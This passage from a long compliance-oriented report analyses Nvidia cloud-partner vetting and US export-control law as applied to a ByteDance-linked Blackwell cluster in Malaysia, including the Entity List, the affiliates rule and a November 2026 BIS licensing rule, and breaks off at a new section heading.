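Cloud partners and distributors have also been involved in such cases. EconoTimes' *Chinese Filings Link Nvidia Partner's Dell Servers to Shanghai AI Firm* (2026) reports that Dell servers bought by Aperia, the Nvidia partner in Singapore that lost its Malaysian data-centre lease in 2025, later appeared in Chinese government filings. The servers contained H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China until late 2023, so a breach would depend on the dates, and the filings alone do not prove one. In a US smuggling case, prosecutors charged the owner of a distributor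 licensed to sell Nvidia chips. Fortune (2025) noted that his LinkedIn profile described his company as a "certified cloud partner". Anyone can write that on a profile, so a lender should confirm the status with Nvidia.

### RiCloud AI and its owner in Shenzhen

RiCloud AI is a data-centre company in San Jose, California. CBS found that the company became an Nvidia partner by December 2025, about ten weeks after it was incorporated, and later became a preferred cloud partner. Its parent, Yuxing InfoTech, is based in Shenzhen and trades on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

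Yuxing's chief executive and co-owner, Cong Yu, has a degree in national defence mobilisation from a college run by the Chinese military. Its chairman, Li Qiang, formerly chaired Global Switch, a data-centre company that Australia's defence department stopped using in 2024 over security concerns. These facts, which CBS found in corporate filings and similar records, should lead to further questions, but an old degree and a former job are weak evidence about what RiCloud does with its chips. The US government has not accused RiCloud or Yuxing of wrongdoing.

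In 2026 RiCloud agreed to lease 300 servers with B300 chips to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese whisky importer, for $120 million. That is almost 200 times Agencia's 2025 profit of $609,000. ChinaTechNews.com's summary also names Li as Agencia's new chairman. If that is right, he chairs both the customer and the supplier's parent, and the rent is weak evidence of what an independent customer would pay. Agencia called its move into data centres part of a review of opportunities outside whisky. It may find paying customers, but until it does, nobody can tell who will use the chips.

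Nvidia may have known all this and approved RiCloud anyway. The location of Yuxing's headquarters was public knowledge, and Chinese ownership does not by itself make a delivery within the United States illegal. If so, Nvidia's checks worked but covered less than many people would assume from the word "preferred". If Nvidia did not know, its staff missed a new customer's ultimate parent, which they could have found in a stock-exchange filing. Either explanation weakens the argument that a partner is safe because Nvidia has cleared it.

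### Megaspeed, from approval to the Entity List

Megaspeed, once Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, is the harder case because it received far more hardware after the four-day approval reported by Bloomberg. According to C4ADS, Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025 and has a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China.

Four days is too short for a new company to have accounts, customers or a record of running servers. Nvidia may have relied on an older business. The US government lists "7Road International" as another name for Megaspeed, which could mean that its staff and operations predate the company. Nvidia would then have needed to check that older business and its owners. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also had a personal relationship with Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang. This gave him a conflict of interest in any approval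 he could influence, whether or not he took part in this one.

The official inquiry took much longer than the approval. AiSeek's *US blacklists Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies* (2026), an automated news summary, gives a timeline, though its dates may be wrong. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024. In May 2025 the department asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June American and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed Alice Huang. The shipments apparently stopped by late July, so the request may have led Nvidia to stop supplying Megaspeed.

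The Entity List notice of 23 November 2026 covered Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including Speedmatrix and Apex. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) quotes the official reason, a "significant risk" that the companies were diverting advanced computing goods or would do so. BIS will by default refuse any licence to supply them.

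Stanciuc's *US blacklists Megaspeed* (2026) gives suspected diversion to China as the reason for the listing. The rule itself is worded more cautiously and does not state that any diversion occurred (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation. For a lender, the listing is damaging even without a conviction because it cuts Megaspeed off from new chips.

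An Nvidia web page still listed Megaspeed as a cloud partner after the US government had blacklisted it, according to *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026). The page may have been out of date, but a compliance officer who used it to check Megaspeed that week would have been misled.

China Money Network's *China AI Financing Records Link $270 Million in Servers* (2026) covers a Reuters review of loan records from companies with links to Alice Huang's family and associates. Five leases in 2024 gave Century Litong, a preferred cloud partner in China, up to 512 servers with a declared value of about $200 million, most of them at a Shanghai data centre.

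The records do not show whether US rules barred the chips from China, and the word "preferred" does not help answer that question. One lease lists the combined computing power of 1,024 chips as "989 PFLOPs". A single H100 peaks at 989 teraflops in 16-bit arithmetic, so the figure is probably the rating of one chip with the wrong unit. The H800, which Nvidia could sell to China until late 2023, has the same rating. Serial numbers and import dates would show whether the rules applied.

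Aolani resembles Megaspeed and RiCloud in some respects that a reviewer should take seriously.

| | Megaspeed | RiCloud AI | Aolani |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from creation to Nvidia's approval | Four days | About ten weeks | A few weeks, by its own account |
| Owners | Unclear, with possible ties to China | Listed company based in Shenzhen | Cayman Islands holding company, with few investors named |
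| Known customer | Alibaba's subsidiary Apex | Agencia Comercial Spirits | ByteDance |
| US government action | Entity List and criminal investigation | No accusation | No public accusation |

A new company with a large Chinese customer is not necessarily diverting chips. Aolani has named another customer and published its plans, and Nvidia has agreed to support its credit, presumably after closer checks than it made in 2023. But Megaspeed also had Nvidia's approval and repeated visits, so these can't replace a lender's own investigation. C4ADS recommends meaningful checks on end users after the sale, which would catch a change of customer that a check before delivery can't.

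### Questions to put to a partner

Some of these questions are for Aolani Cloud and others are for Aivres. Both companies should answer in writing and attach the relevant document.

| Question | Answer that should cause concern |
|---|---|
| Which legal entity holds the Nvidia status, on which track and at what level? | A logo, a profile or a web listing, with no recent letter from Nvidia |
| When did the company start trading, and when did Nvidia approve it? | Approval within days or weeks, with no earlier business to explain it |
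| Who is the ultimate parent, and who else holds a large stake? | "We are an American company", or a chain that ends at a holding company |
| Did Nvidia clear this order, for this site and this customer? | A reference to partner status or to an earlier, smaller order |
| Has Nvidia confirmed supply since 1 December 2026? | An order through Aivres for racks it has not yet built, with no proof that it holds the chips |
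| Did every chip come from Nvidia or an authorised seller? | An unnamed broker, or a price with no warranty |
| Who exports the racks, and where does title pass? | The buyer's agent collects them, and the server maker does not know the final address |
| Who will use the chips, and how will they pay? | A customer whose profits could not cover the rent, or who shares directors with the supplier |
| What share of capacity goes to companies with a Chinese parent? | A figure based only on where the customers' subsidiaries have their registered offices |
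| Who will repair the racks if the server maker can't get parts? | No named company, or one that needs Nvidia's consent and has not asked for it |

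## Whether the deal was lawful when it was reported

Nvidia's approval of a cloud company has no legal force. Whether the sale to Aolani needed a licence depends on the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS writes and enforces. On the facts the Journal reported, the plan was probably lawful in practice in March 2026, meaning that BIS would not have acted against it. The published regulations still required a licence to send the racks to Malaysia, but BIS had stopped enforcing that requirement without repealing it.

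An exporter has to check what the item is, where it is going, who owns the buyer, whether any company involved is on a restricted-party list, and what the buyer will do with the item. If any one of these triggers a licence requirement, shipping without a licence is unlawful.

### Are the racks controlled?

BIS grades AI chips by "total processing performance", a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. A score of 4,800 or more puts a chip in the most tightly controlled category, 3A090.a. A B200 performs about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second without sparsity, so it scores about 40,000 and falls in that category.

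The same rules apply when the chip is built into a rack. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirms that "advanced computing items" include computers and other products that contain such chips.

The looser policy of January 2026 did not cover the B200 either. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) let officials consider exports to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal, if a chip scored below 21,000 and had memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies, with a score of about 15,800, but the B200 exceeds both limits. Its memory bandwidth is about 8,000 gigabytes a second.

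### Did a shipment to Malaysia need a licence?

Before 2025, exporting such servers to Malaysia did not require a US licence, provided that neither the buyer nor its parent was from a restricted country. BIS required licences for China and a few dozen other destinations, but not for Malaysia. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the licence requirement to the whole world, with exceptions mainly for close allies.

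Malaysia was not one of those allies. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) includes an exception that allowed each buyer, without a licence, chips with a combined score of 26.9 million a year, which is about 670 B200s, or nine racks. The reported 500 racks would have been more than fifty times that limit.

Companies were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, and its head told staff not to enforce it in the meantime, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). An agency has to publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, to repeal a regulation. BIS had promised a notice but not yet published it when the law firm Baker McKenzie wrote *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*, so the wording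 of the regulations had not changed.

This was still the case a year later. On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS should also have submitted its announcement of the policy to both houses of Congress before it took effect. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the announcement was itself a rule, because the policy applied generally, had future effect and implemented agency policy. The law firm Pillsbury concluded from this that the AI Diffusion Rule "remains legally in effect". AGORA, a database of AI laws, calls the same rule "defunct". That fairly describes how BIS treated the rule, but a lawyer couldn't rely on that description.

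So in March 2026 the rules still required a licence for a shipment to Malaysia, but BIS was not enforcing the requirement. The exporter, presumably Aivres, took some risk by relying on that policy, because the government generally has five years to bring an export case and a later administration could decide to enforce the requirement. The risk was probably small. A court would be reluctant to punish a company for believing BIS's public announcement, and BIS continued to describe the policy as valid after GAO's decision.

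Baker Botts, another law firm, noted reports in 2025 that the Trump administration was drafting separate limits on chip exports to Malaysia and Thailand. These limits do not seem to have been in force by March 2026, since the guidance that BIS issued in May still treated the Diffusion Rule as the only reason exports to a country like Malaysia would need a licence.

### Who is the buyer's ultimate parent?

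Since 17 November 2023, an exporter has needed a licence to supply these chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Country Group D:5 or Macau. This "headquarters rule" applies wherever the company is located. If ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary Spring (SG) had bought the 500 racks for Malaysia, the seller would have needed a licence, and BIS would have presumed that it should refuse. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives almost the same example, a Singapore customer with a Chinese parent.

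The January 2026 opening meant that ByteDance in Beijing could hope for a licence to import H200s. It did not change this part of the law, so ByteDance's subsidiary in Singapore still faced a presumption of refusal for the same chips.

Aolani is headquartered in Singapore, so it passes this test unless its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. Its holding company's registration in the Cayman Islands doesn't settle this, because the rule depends on where the parent has its headquarters. ByteDance's top company is also registered in the Cayman Islands. Most of Aolani's shareholders are unnamed, so an outsider can't confirm that it passes.

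A harder problem is that the rule covers items that are "for" a company with a Chinese parent. On the usual reading, the racks were for Aolani. The regulations define an end user narrowly, as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" the item, and ByteDance would use the racks without receiving them. One of the Diffusion Rule's exceptions also supports this reading, because it treats the owner of the chips as the "ultimate consignee". The argument is weaker for a cluster with a single tenant than for a cloud with hundreds of customers. If Aolani ordered 500 racks because ByteDance had agreed to rent them all, it would be natural to say that the racks were for ByteDance.

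### What BIS clarified in May 2026

When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement, exporters could not tell whether the headquarters rule still applied, as Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* explains. The headquarters rule was originally in section 744.23 of the regulations, among the controls on particular users, but the Diffusion Rule had moved it, for the most powerful chips, into section 742.6 as part of the worldwide requirement. An exporter who believed that the headquarters rule no longer applied could have sold Blackwell racks directly to a ByteDance subsidiary in Malaysia.

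On 31 May 2026, less than three weeks after GAO's decision, BIS issued its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The guidance states that the headquarters rule had applied all along, because it predated the Diffusion Rule and BIS had stopped enforcing only the requirements that the Diffusion Rule added. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) attributes the guidance to questions from industry.

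The earlier confusion gave little defence to a seller who had supplied a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary without a licence in the previous year. BIS had restated its policy of refusing such licences in January 2026, and that policy would have had no purpose if no licence were required. The guidance directs exporters to the procedure for reporting their own violations.

The May guidance did not change the legal position of a cloud company without a Chinese parent. The licence requirement depends on which company the chips are for, and BIS did not extend it to a cloud company's customers. ByteDance's subsidiaries therefore could not buy the racks, but Aolani could buy them and rent them to those subsidiaries. Proving from the guidance that the Malaysian plan was illegal would require showing either that Aolani's ultimate parent is Chinese or that ByteDance was the real recipient.

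BIS also said that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require "bona fide operators" of data centres that already had such chips to stop using, storing, servicing or disposing of them. The regulations otherwise forbid anyone to knowingly use or service an illegally exported item. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) interprets the allowance as covering data centres that may have received their chips without a valid licence.

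If Aolani did turn out to have a Chinese parent, it might therefore have been able to keep running the racks it already had, but it could not have counted on receiving more. BIS did not define "bona fide operator", and Baker McKenzie (2026) advised operators to reassess their obligations before taking on new customers, expanding capacity or changing their services. BIS can withdraw the allowance at any time, which makes it unsuitable as security for a five-year loan.

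### Was a listed company a party to the deal?

The Entity List applies when a listed company takes part in a transaction as the purchaser, an intermediary, the recipient or the end user. Neither ByteDance nor Aolani was on the list in March 2026. Inspur Group and Inspur Electronic were, and Aivres had belonged to Inspur Electronic until at least mid-2023. That connection raises separate questions about Nvidia's sale to Aivres and Aivres's export of the servers to Malaysia.

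If Nvidia delivered the chips to Aivres in California, it did not export anything. The regulations control goods that leave the United States or move between or within foreign countries, so an American company can normally sell a B200 to another American company without a licence, even if the buyer has a Chinese owner. The seller must still refuse if it knows the buyer will export the chips illegally.

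Whether the deal was lawful could depend on where Aivres took delivery. The headquarters rule covers every destination outside the United States, so Nvidia might have needed a licence to hand boards to Aivres in Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips, if Aivres's ultimate parent was Chinese. The May guidance sets no ownership threshold for a parent company, so Inspur's reported one-third interest might be enough to make it the parent. Delivery abroad is unlikely, because Aivres reportedly bought the chips for the Indonesian deal in California, but a delivery note would show where it took place.

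Aivres was the exporter when it shipped the racks to Aolani. The Entity List does not bar a company from exporting merely because its owner is listed. The owner becomes a party to the sale if it buys the racks, handles them in transit or uses them, but not by collecting a dividend. An investigator should check whether any Inspur company paid for parts, appeared on the shipping documents or was going to receive equipment for repair. Sending faulty B200s to Inspur's engineers in China under a repair contract would break the rules even if the original sale was lawful.

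Aivres also could not lawfully act for Inspur in secret. BIS's FAQs warn exporters about any company, related or not, that acts as an agent, front or shell for a listed one, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*. None of the accounts of the Malaysian plan describes Aivres acting for Inspur. Aivres kept its staff and offices when it changed its name, which is a reason to check whether it did, but not evidence that Inspur was behind a particular sale.

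### How the 50% rule works and why it did not apply

Reports about Aivres often mention a 50% ownership rule, which BIS introduced on 29 September 2025 because listed companies could avoid the restrictions by setting up new subsidiaries. Until then, the restrictions did not apply to a subsidiary that was legally separate from its listed parent unless BIS listed it too. BIS gave the example of a listed Chinese company's sales office in Malaysia, which the old rules did not cover unless the seller had information that the goods were intended for the company in China.

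BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) extends the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed companies together own at least 50%, directly or indirectly. If one listed company owns 35% of a foreign business and another owns 15%, the business is covered, and so is any foreign company in which it owns at least 50%. Thompson Hine's *BIS Expands Entity List End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025) points out that a parent is not covered just because its subsidiary is on the list.

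The affiliates rule did not apply to Aivres in March 2026. BIS states that the rule covers only foreign companies and imposes no restrictions on American companies with listed owners. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) had also suspended the rule from 10 November 2025, six weeks after it took effect. Asia Times implies that a larger stake would have brought Aivres under the rule by contrasting Inspur's 33% stake with the 50% threshold. Even with the rule in force, a larger stake would not have done so, because Aivres is an American company.

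The calculation is still worth doing because Aivres may have foreign sister companies with the same owners, such as the possible one in Taiwan. Here is how the rule would treat a foreign company with each ownership chain reported for Aivres.

| Reported ownership | Would the 50% rule cover a foreign company? |
|---|---|
| Inspur Electronic owns 100% (WireScreen) | Yes, because Inspur Electronic is itself on the list |
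| An unnamed company, one third owned by Inspur, owns an unknown share (PC Gamer) | Yes, if that company is Inspur Electronic and it owns at least half |
| Inspur owns 33% and the other owners are unknown (Asia Times) | Only if other listed companies own at least 17% |
| It shares an owner with Inspur Electronic (Eastmoney columnist) | Only if listed companies own at least half, for example if Inspur Group is the majority owner |
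| China Greatwall has full control (Chinese commentators) | No, unless listed companies own at least half of China Greatwall |

Inspur Electronic, which owns 100% of Aivres, has itself been on the list since March 2025. Inspur Group's indirect stake, which is 33% in the ownership chain from WireScreen, would not meet the threshold on its own.

In the PC Gamer, Asia Times and Eastmoney versions, too little is known about the shareholdings to say firmly whether the deal was lawful. Under the rule, an exporter who knows of a listed owner but not the size of its stake must find out the size, find an exception or apply for a licence. A large minority stake or a shared director is a warning sign that requires further checks.

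The rule is still suspended. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027, and DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extra two months to the US-China trade truce. Kharon, which sells ownership data to compliance departments, warns that the ban on fronts and agents still applies during the suspension.

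If the suspension ends in January, the change will matter more for Aolani than for Aivres, because Aolani is a foreign buyer with mostly unnamed shareholders. Liability under the rule is strict, so a seller can face a penalty even if it did not know about a listed owner. Any server maker with racks still to deliver would then have good reason to demand Aolani's full share register.

### Does renting count as an export?

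In March 2026, giving a customer remote access to a cloud service did not normally require a US export licence. The law firm Morgan Lewis describes it as longstanding policy at the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that such access, "without more", is not an export. BIS therefore required no licence from Aolani simply for giving ByteDance an account, and it did not change this until November 2026.

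That policy had limits, which BIS set out in a statement about chips used to train AI models, published in May 2025 on the day it abandoned the Diffusion Rule. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a model is for military-intelligence work or weapons of mass destruction on behalf of a company headquartered in China. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability of such use, so a cloud company can't protect itself by refusing to ask. BIS could also put a foreign cloud company on the Entity List for supporting such training even if it had broken no export rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

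The Malaysian cluster was reportedly meant for commercial research and services for ByteDance's customers abroad, which would not trigger these controls. But Aolani would have had to know enough about its customer's work to notice if that purpose changed, and it might see very little of that work under a bare-metal lease.

The lease terms could also make ByteDance look less like a cloud customer and more like the recipient of the racks, if they let it remove the racks, buy them cheaply at the end of the contract or keep Aolani's staff out of the server room. Aolani says customers neither own the chips nor have claims over them, which would support treating ByteDance as a cloud customer, but only the contract can confirm this. A large prepayment does not by itself make ByteDance the owner.

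The Diffusion Rule, if BIS had enforced it, would also have restricted ByteDance's export of the finished models. It controlled the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, including models trained abroad on American chips. At 40% of its peak speed, the Malaysian cluster would reach that total in about 16 days. ByteDance would then have needed a licence to send the weights to Beijing, and BIS warned cloud companies in the rule to ask such customers whether they planned to export the model. BIS dropped these controls with the rest of the rule, so in March 2026 ByteDance could have trained a large commercial model in Malaysia and copied it to China.

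### Did the plan follow the rules or defeat their purpose?

Nvidia argues that the rules allowed such clouds "by design". The history gives this some support, because BIS knew that Chinese companies were renting chips abroad, had a rule that would have restricted it, and chose not to enforce that rule. Even Republican senator Dave McCormick, who backed a bill to control remote access, said that under current law BIS "has no authority to require a license" for it, according to Asia Times. Lawyers had told the Journal that the similar Indonesian deal was legal too.

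This case relies heavily on assumptions. Tom's Hardware reports Nvidia's view that ByteDance may use the cluster as long as those who built it complied with US export controls. Whether they complied is in dispute, and the answer depends on Aolani's ownership, ByteDance's contract and the route of the chips, none of which is public. It also depends on the legal force of a press release that GAO found defective. A bank's lawyer could reasonably have called the plan low-risk in March 2026, but would have been wrong to certify that it complied with every published rule.

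Critics argue that the deal undermines the purpose of the headquarters rule, which BIS wrote to stop Chinese companies from obtaining through foreign subsidiaries what they could not import. If ByteDance rents all 36,000 chips for several years, it gets almost everything ownership would have given it. TechRepublic calls this a central weakness in the controls, because they restrict where chips go but not necessarily who uses them. Baker Botts recounts a reported case in which a Chinese company's engineers carried 80 terabytes of training data to Malaysian data centres to build models there and take them home.

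Defenders can answer that renting leaves the United States with more control than selling. The racks stay outside China, so American officials may be able to inspect them, and Washington can cut off a tenant more easily than it can recover a smuggled chip. Nvidia adds that refusing the business would send it to foreign competitors. These are good arguments against treating a lease like smuggling, but they are less convincing about the models, because cutting off a customer doesn't remove weights it has already copied.

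The critics are probably right if the export controls were meant to limit Chinese AI companies' computing power, and Nvidia is probably right if they were meant to keep the hardware out of China. BIS had not clearly chosen between these aims. In January 2026 it required anyone seeking to export H200s to China to list remote users with Chinese parent companies, but it did not require such a list for exports of far more powerful chips to Malaysia.

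## What the US rule of November 2026 means for the cluster

On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule aimed at arrangements like the one Aolani reportedly planned with ByteDance. ByteDance can still rent Blackwell chips in Malaysia, but anything beyond about 300 B200s now needs a US licence. Nearly every new Blackwell rack bound for Malaysia also needs a licence, whoever will use it.

The rule (RIN 0694-AK50) has been in force since 19 November. It is an "interim final rule", so companies must obey it now, but BIS may still change it. Comments are due by 19 January 2027. The rule also repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, so exporters to Malaysia no longer depend on a promise not to enforce it.

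### The licence that depends on the customer

An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use advanced chips to provide "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Country Group D:5 or Macau. ByteDance's Singapore subsidiaries therefore count as Chinese customers. The text from the Bureau of Industry and Security covers data centres "wherever located", including those in Malaysia, although the summary line of *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the rule as restricting sales to data centres "in arms-embargoed nations".

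"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, the score BIS uses to grade chips. A B200 scores about 40,000, so 300 of them reach the limit, and a cluster exceeds it with its fifth NVL72 rack. The reported cluster would score about 1.44 billion, or 120 times the limit. The limit is about 760 chips for H100s, so Aolani's older lease to ByteDance may need a licence too.

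Three hundred B200s are enough for experiments and small services, but too few to train a leading model. At 40% of their peak speed, they would take almost two years to repeat the training of Llama 3 405B, compared with about six days for the full cluster.

Aolani can't avoid the limit by spreading ByteDance's racks over several connected buildings. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS counts "linked data centers" together, meaning sites that operate as one by sharing resources, balancing workloads and copying data over a network. The rule also covers indirect access, so putting a reseller between Aolani and ByteDance wouldn't avoid the limit either. ByteDance could perhaps rent 250 chips from each of several unconnected cloud companies. That would work poorly for training a large model but adequately for running smaller ones for its users.

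BIS is less clear about how to count several Chinese customers at one site. It refers to "companies" in one passage and "an entity" in another, and Morrison Foerster recommends that the industry comment on how aggregation works. Until BIS explains, a cautious operator would count all its Chinese customers together.

The rule also applies to racks bought from a server maker outside the United States. Many US export rules exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but this one has no such exemption. A Taiwanese company that builds B200s into its own racks has to ask the same questions as Aivres.

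The licence requirement still applies after delivery. US export law treats a change in how someone uses a chip within a foreign country as a "transfer", even if the chip never moves. If Aolani bought racks for European customers and later wanted to rent them to ByteDance, it would need a licence first.

BIS reviews these applications case by case. ByteDance would face a stricter standard as a buyer, because BIS presumes it should refuse sales to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

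BIS also does not require a licence for "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show each user. TikTok depends on such a system to pick the next video, so ByteDance could argue that a cluster used for that purpose is exempt. But the Malaysian chips were reportedly for AI research and for products like the chatbot Dola, which is not a recommender system.

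The exemption will be hard to police. The same B200 can train a recommender and a language model on the same day, and a cloud company that rents out bare-metal servers may not notice the difference. A lender should treat the exemption as a reason to lend only if the contract limits ByteDance to the exempt use and gives Aolani some way to check.

### The licence that depends on the country

BIS now also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The requirement has no minimum quantity comparable to the 12 million points, and it applies even if the data centre has no Chinese customers.

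The rule excludes recipients that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in the United States, if the exporter files the required reports. This would help an American cloud company that puts its own chips in Johor, but not Aolani, which is based in Singapore. Having an American customer such as FriendliAI probably wouldn't be enough either, because a customer that rents chips over a network does not receive them. Aivres's Californian headquarters are also irrelevant, since the exclusion depends on the recipient, not the exporter.

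The American company in Johor would still need the customer licence if it rented more than the permitted amount to ByteDance.

The country requirement covers transfers within Malaysia as well as shipments to it. If Aolani defaulted on its loan, the bank would need either a licence to sell the racks to another Malaysian cloud company or a buyer that qualifies for the American exclusion. This makes the chips weaker collateral than they were in March.

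### How the rule treats Aolani's existing and planned racks

| Racks | Licence because of the customer? | Licence because of the country? | Who would apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running for ByteDance in Malaysia before 19 November | Yes, by 17 February 2027 | Not while they stay with the same owner and use | Aolani |
| Ordered for ByteDance but not shipped | Yes, before shipment | Yes | The server maker |
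| Planned 500 megawatts in Malaysia | If Chinese companies will use more than the limit | Yes, whoever the customers are | The server maker |
| Planned site in the Philippines | If Chinese companies will use more than the limit | No | The server maker, if a licence is needed |

The table assumes that ByteDance uses more than the limit and that none of its work qualifies for the recommender exemption.

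The rule gives the most relief to **racks already running**. A data centre that was providing significant computing power to Chinese companies before the rule was published has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If it has none by then, it can "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for Aolani because it expects 22,000 more chips in early 2027 and plans for many more.

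The rule requires Aolani to obtain the licence in that time, not just apply for it. Under a 1995 executive order, US agencies have 90 days to decide an export licence application or refer it to the president, and some delays do not count towards the 90 days. An application filed in early December could therefore still be undecided on 17 February. Aolani would then have to get an assurance from BIS, reduce ByteDance's use to the limit or risk continuing without a licence. Reducing ByteDance's use to 300 B200s would mean finding new customers for more than 99% of the reported cluster.

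The relief covers data centres that want to "continue" a service. If ByteDance had not started using some racks by 19 November, switching them on for ByteDance looks like a new use that needs a licence first, even if the racks were already in the building. An inspector would need the customer's usage records as well as the delivery dates to tell which racks qualify.

Applying also carries a legal risk. Morrison Foerster notes that the BIS rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access. A licence application could lead BIS to ask how the existing racks reached Malaysia, so Aolani's lawyers would have to avoid conceding that the original shipments were unlawful.

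**Racks ordered but not shipped** need both licences. BIS allows 30 days, until about 19 December, for some shipments that were already on their way when the rule took effect, subject to conditions. A signed contract or a paid deposit does not qualify an order for this exception. If Aivres still had part of the order in its California factory on 19 November, it could no longer send those racks to Aolani without a licence.

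**The 500 megawatts in Malaysia** are covered only by letters of intent, and operations are due to start in the second half of 2027, so Aolani has time to change the plan. It could avoid the customer licence by giving up Chinese customers, but it would still need BIS's permission for almost every advanced chip. A landlord that builds for Aolani before the licences arrive could end up with an expensive empty building. The landlord would be safer if the lease, or at least each stage of construction, depended on the licences.

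The licences matter sooner for the smaller expansion. Up to 12,000 of the 22,000 chips due in early 2027 appear to be for Malaysia.

**The site in the Philippines** needs no country licence, even though Aolani is a Singapore company, because that requirement depends on where the chips are sent. This makes the project with YCO Cloud the easiest of Aolani's plans to carry out. But the customer licence requirement still applies there. The site will use B300s, which score higher than B200s, so ByteDance would reach the limit with fewer than 300 chips.

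Aolani could move more of its expansion to the Philippines, and competitors may do the same. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with new licence requirements, import restrictions or a lower standing in the US export-control system. A sudden rise in Philippine orders from companies with Chinese customers would be an obvious sign for BIS to look for.

### What an application would have to show

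The exporter, usually the server maker, applies for the licence for new racks. For a later change of use, BIS requires the owner or operator of the data centre, or whoever else makes the transfer, to apply. In Malaysia, Aolani operates the chips and a landlord operates the building, so either might count as a data-centre operator. Aolani is the natural applicant because it provides the computing power and holds the customer contract. The landlord should still ask for a copy of the licence.

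BIS expects "robust due diligence" on customers, including direct or indirect ownership or control by people in China or the other restricted places. An applicant for the Malaysian cluster would have to give at least the name and ultimate parent of the ByteDance company on the contract, the number of chips that company will use and what it will use them for. BIS says it is concerned that advanced models could support weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation, so the applicant would also have to explain how it would prevent such uses.

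Officials might ask for conditions like those in the BIS rule of January 2026, which opened the way for H200 exports to China. That rule required applicants to show that the recipient would screen its remote users and block unauthorised ones. An independent laboratory also had to confirm the chips' capabilities before they left the United States. These conditions do not automatically apply to Malaysia, but a company that already screens remote users and blocks unauthorised ones would have a better case.

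The rule makes Aolani's private ownership a practical problem. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* that the rule presumes an exporter knows of a prohibited use if a foreign data centre will not or cannot disclose who owns it. A server maker that ships to Aolani without learning who its shareholders are would risk falling under that presumption, including on shipments to the Philippines. BIS would probably also want to know about K3 Ventures, which has invested in both Aolani and ByteDance.

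Neither Aolani nor BIS had announced a licence application for the cluster by 7 December. This is weak evidence that there was none, because US law generally requires BIS to keep such applications confidential.

### Nvidia's halt to shipments

The Financial Times reported Nvidia's halt to Dell and Supermicro shipments on 26 November. Secondary accounts don't name the four Southeast Asian countries affected, but they are almost certainly Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, the only four in the region that the rule covers.

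A halt makes sense as a first response to the rule, because any of these shipments might now need a licence and the server makers would have to separate customers that qualify for the American exclusion from the rest. So the halt is not evidence that Nvidia suspects a particular customer. It could end as server makers obtain licences, or become permanent for customers whose shipments can't be licensed.

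Aivres was not among the companies named in the report, and nobody has said publicly whether Nvidia gave it the same instruction. That may make little difference, since Nvidia told Reuters five days later that it had no plans to sell to Aivres. Aivres may still have chips from earlier deliveries, but it would need a licence to send them to Aolani in Malaysia. Replacing Aivres with Dell or Supermicro would not speed up delivery of the racks during the halt.

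The rule probably doesn't cover the Philippines. A larger server maker could therefore supply the site there if Nvidia allocated the chips and nobody had reason to think that Chinese companies would use too many of them.

### Why the banks stopped

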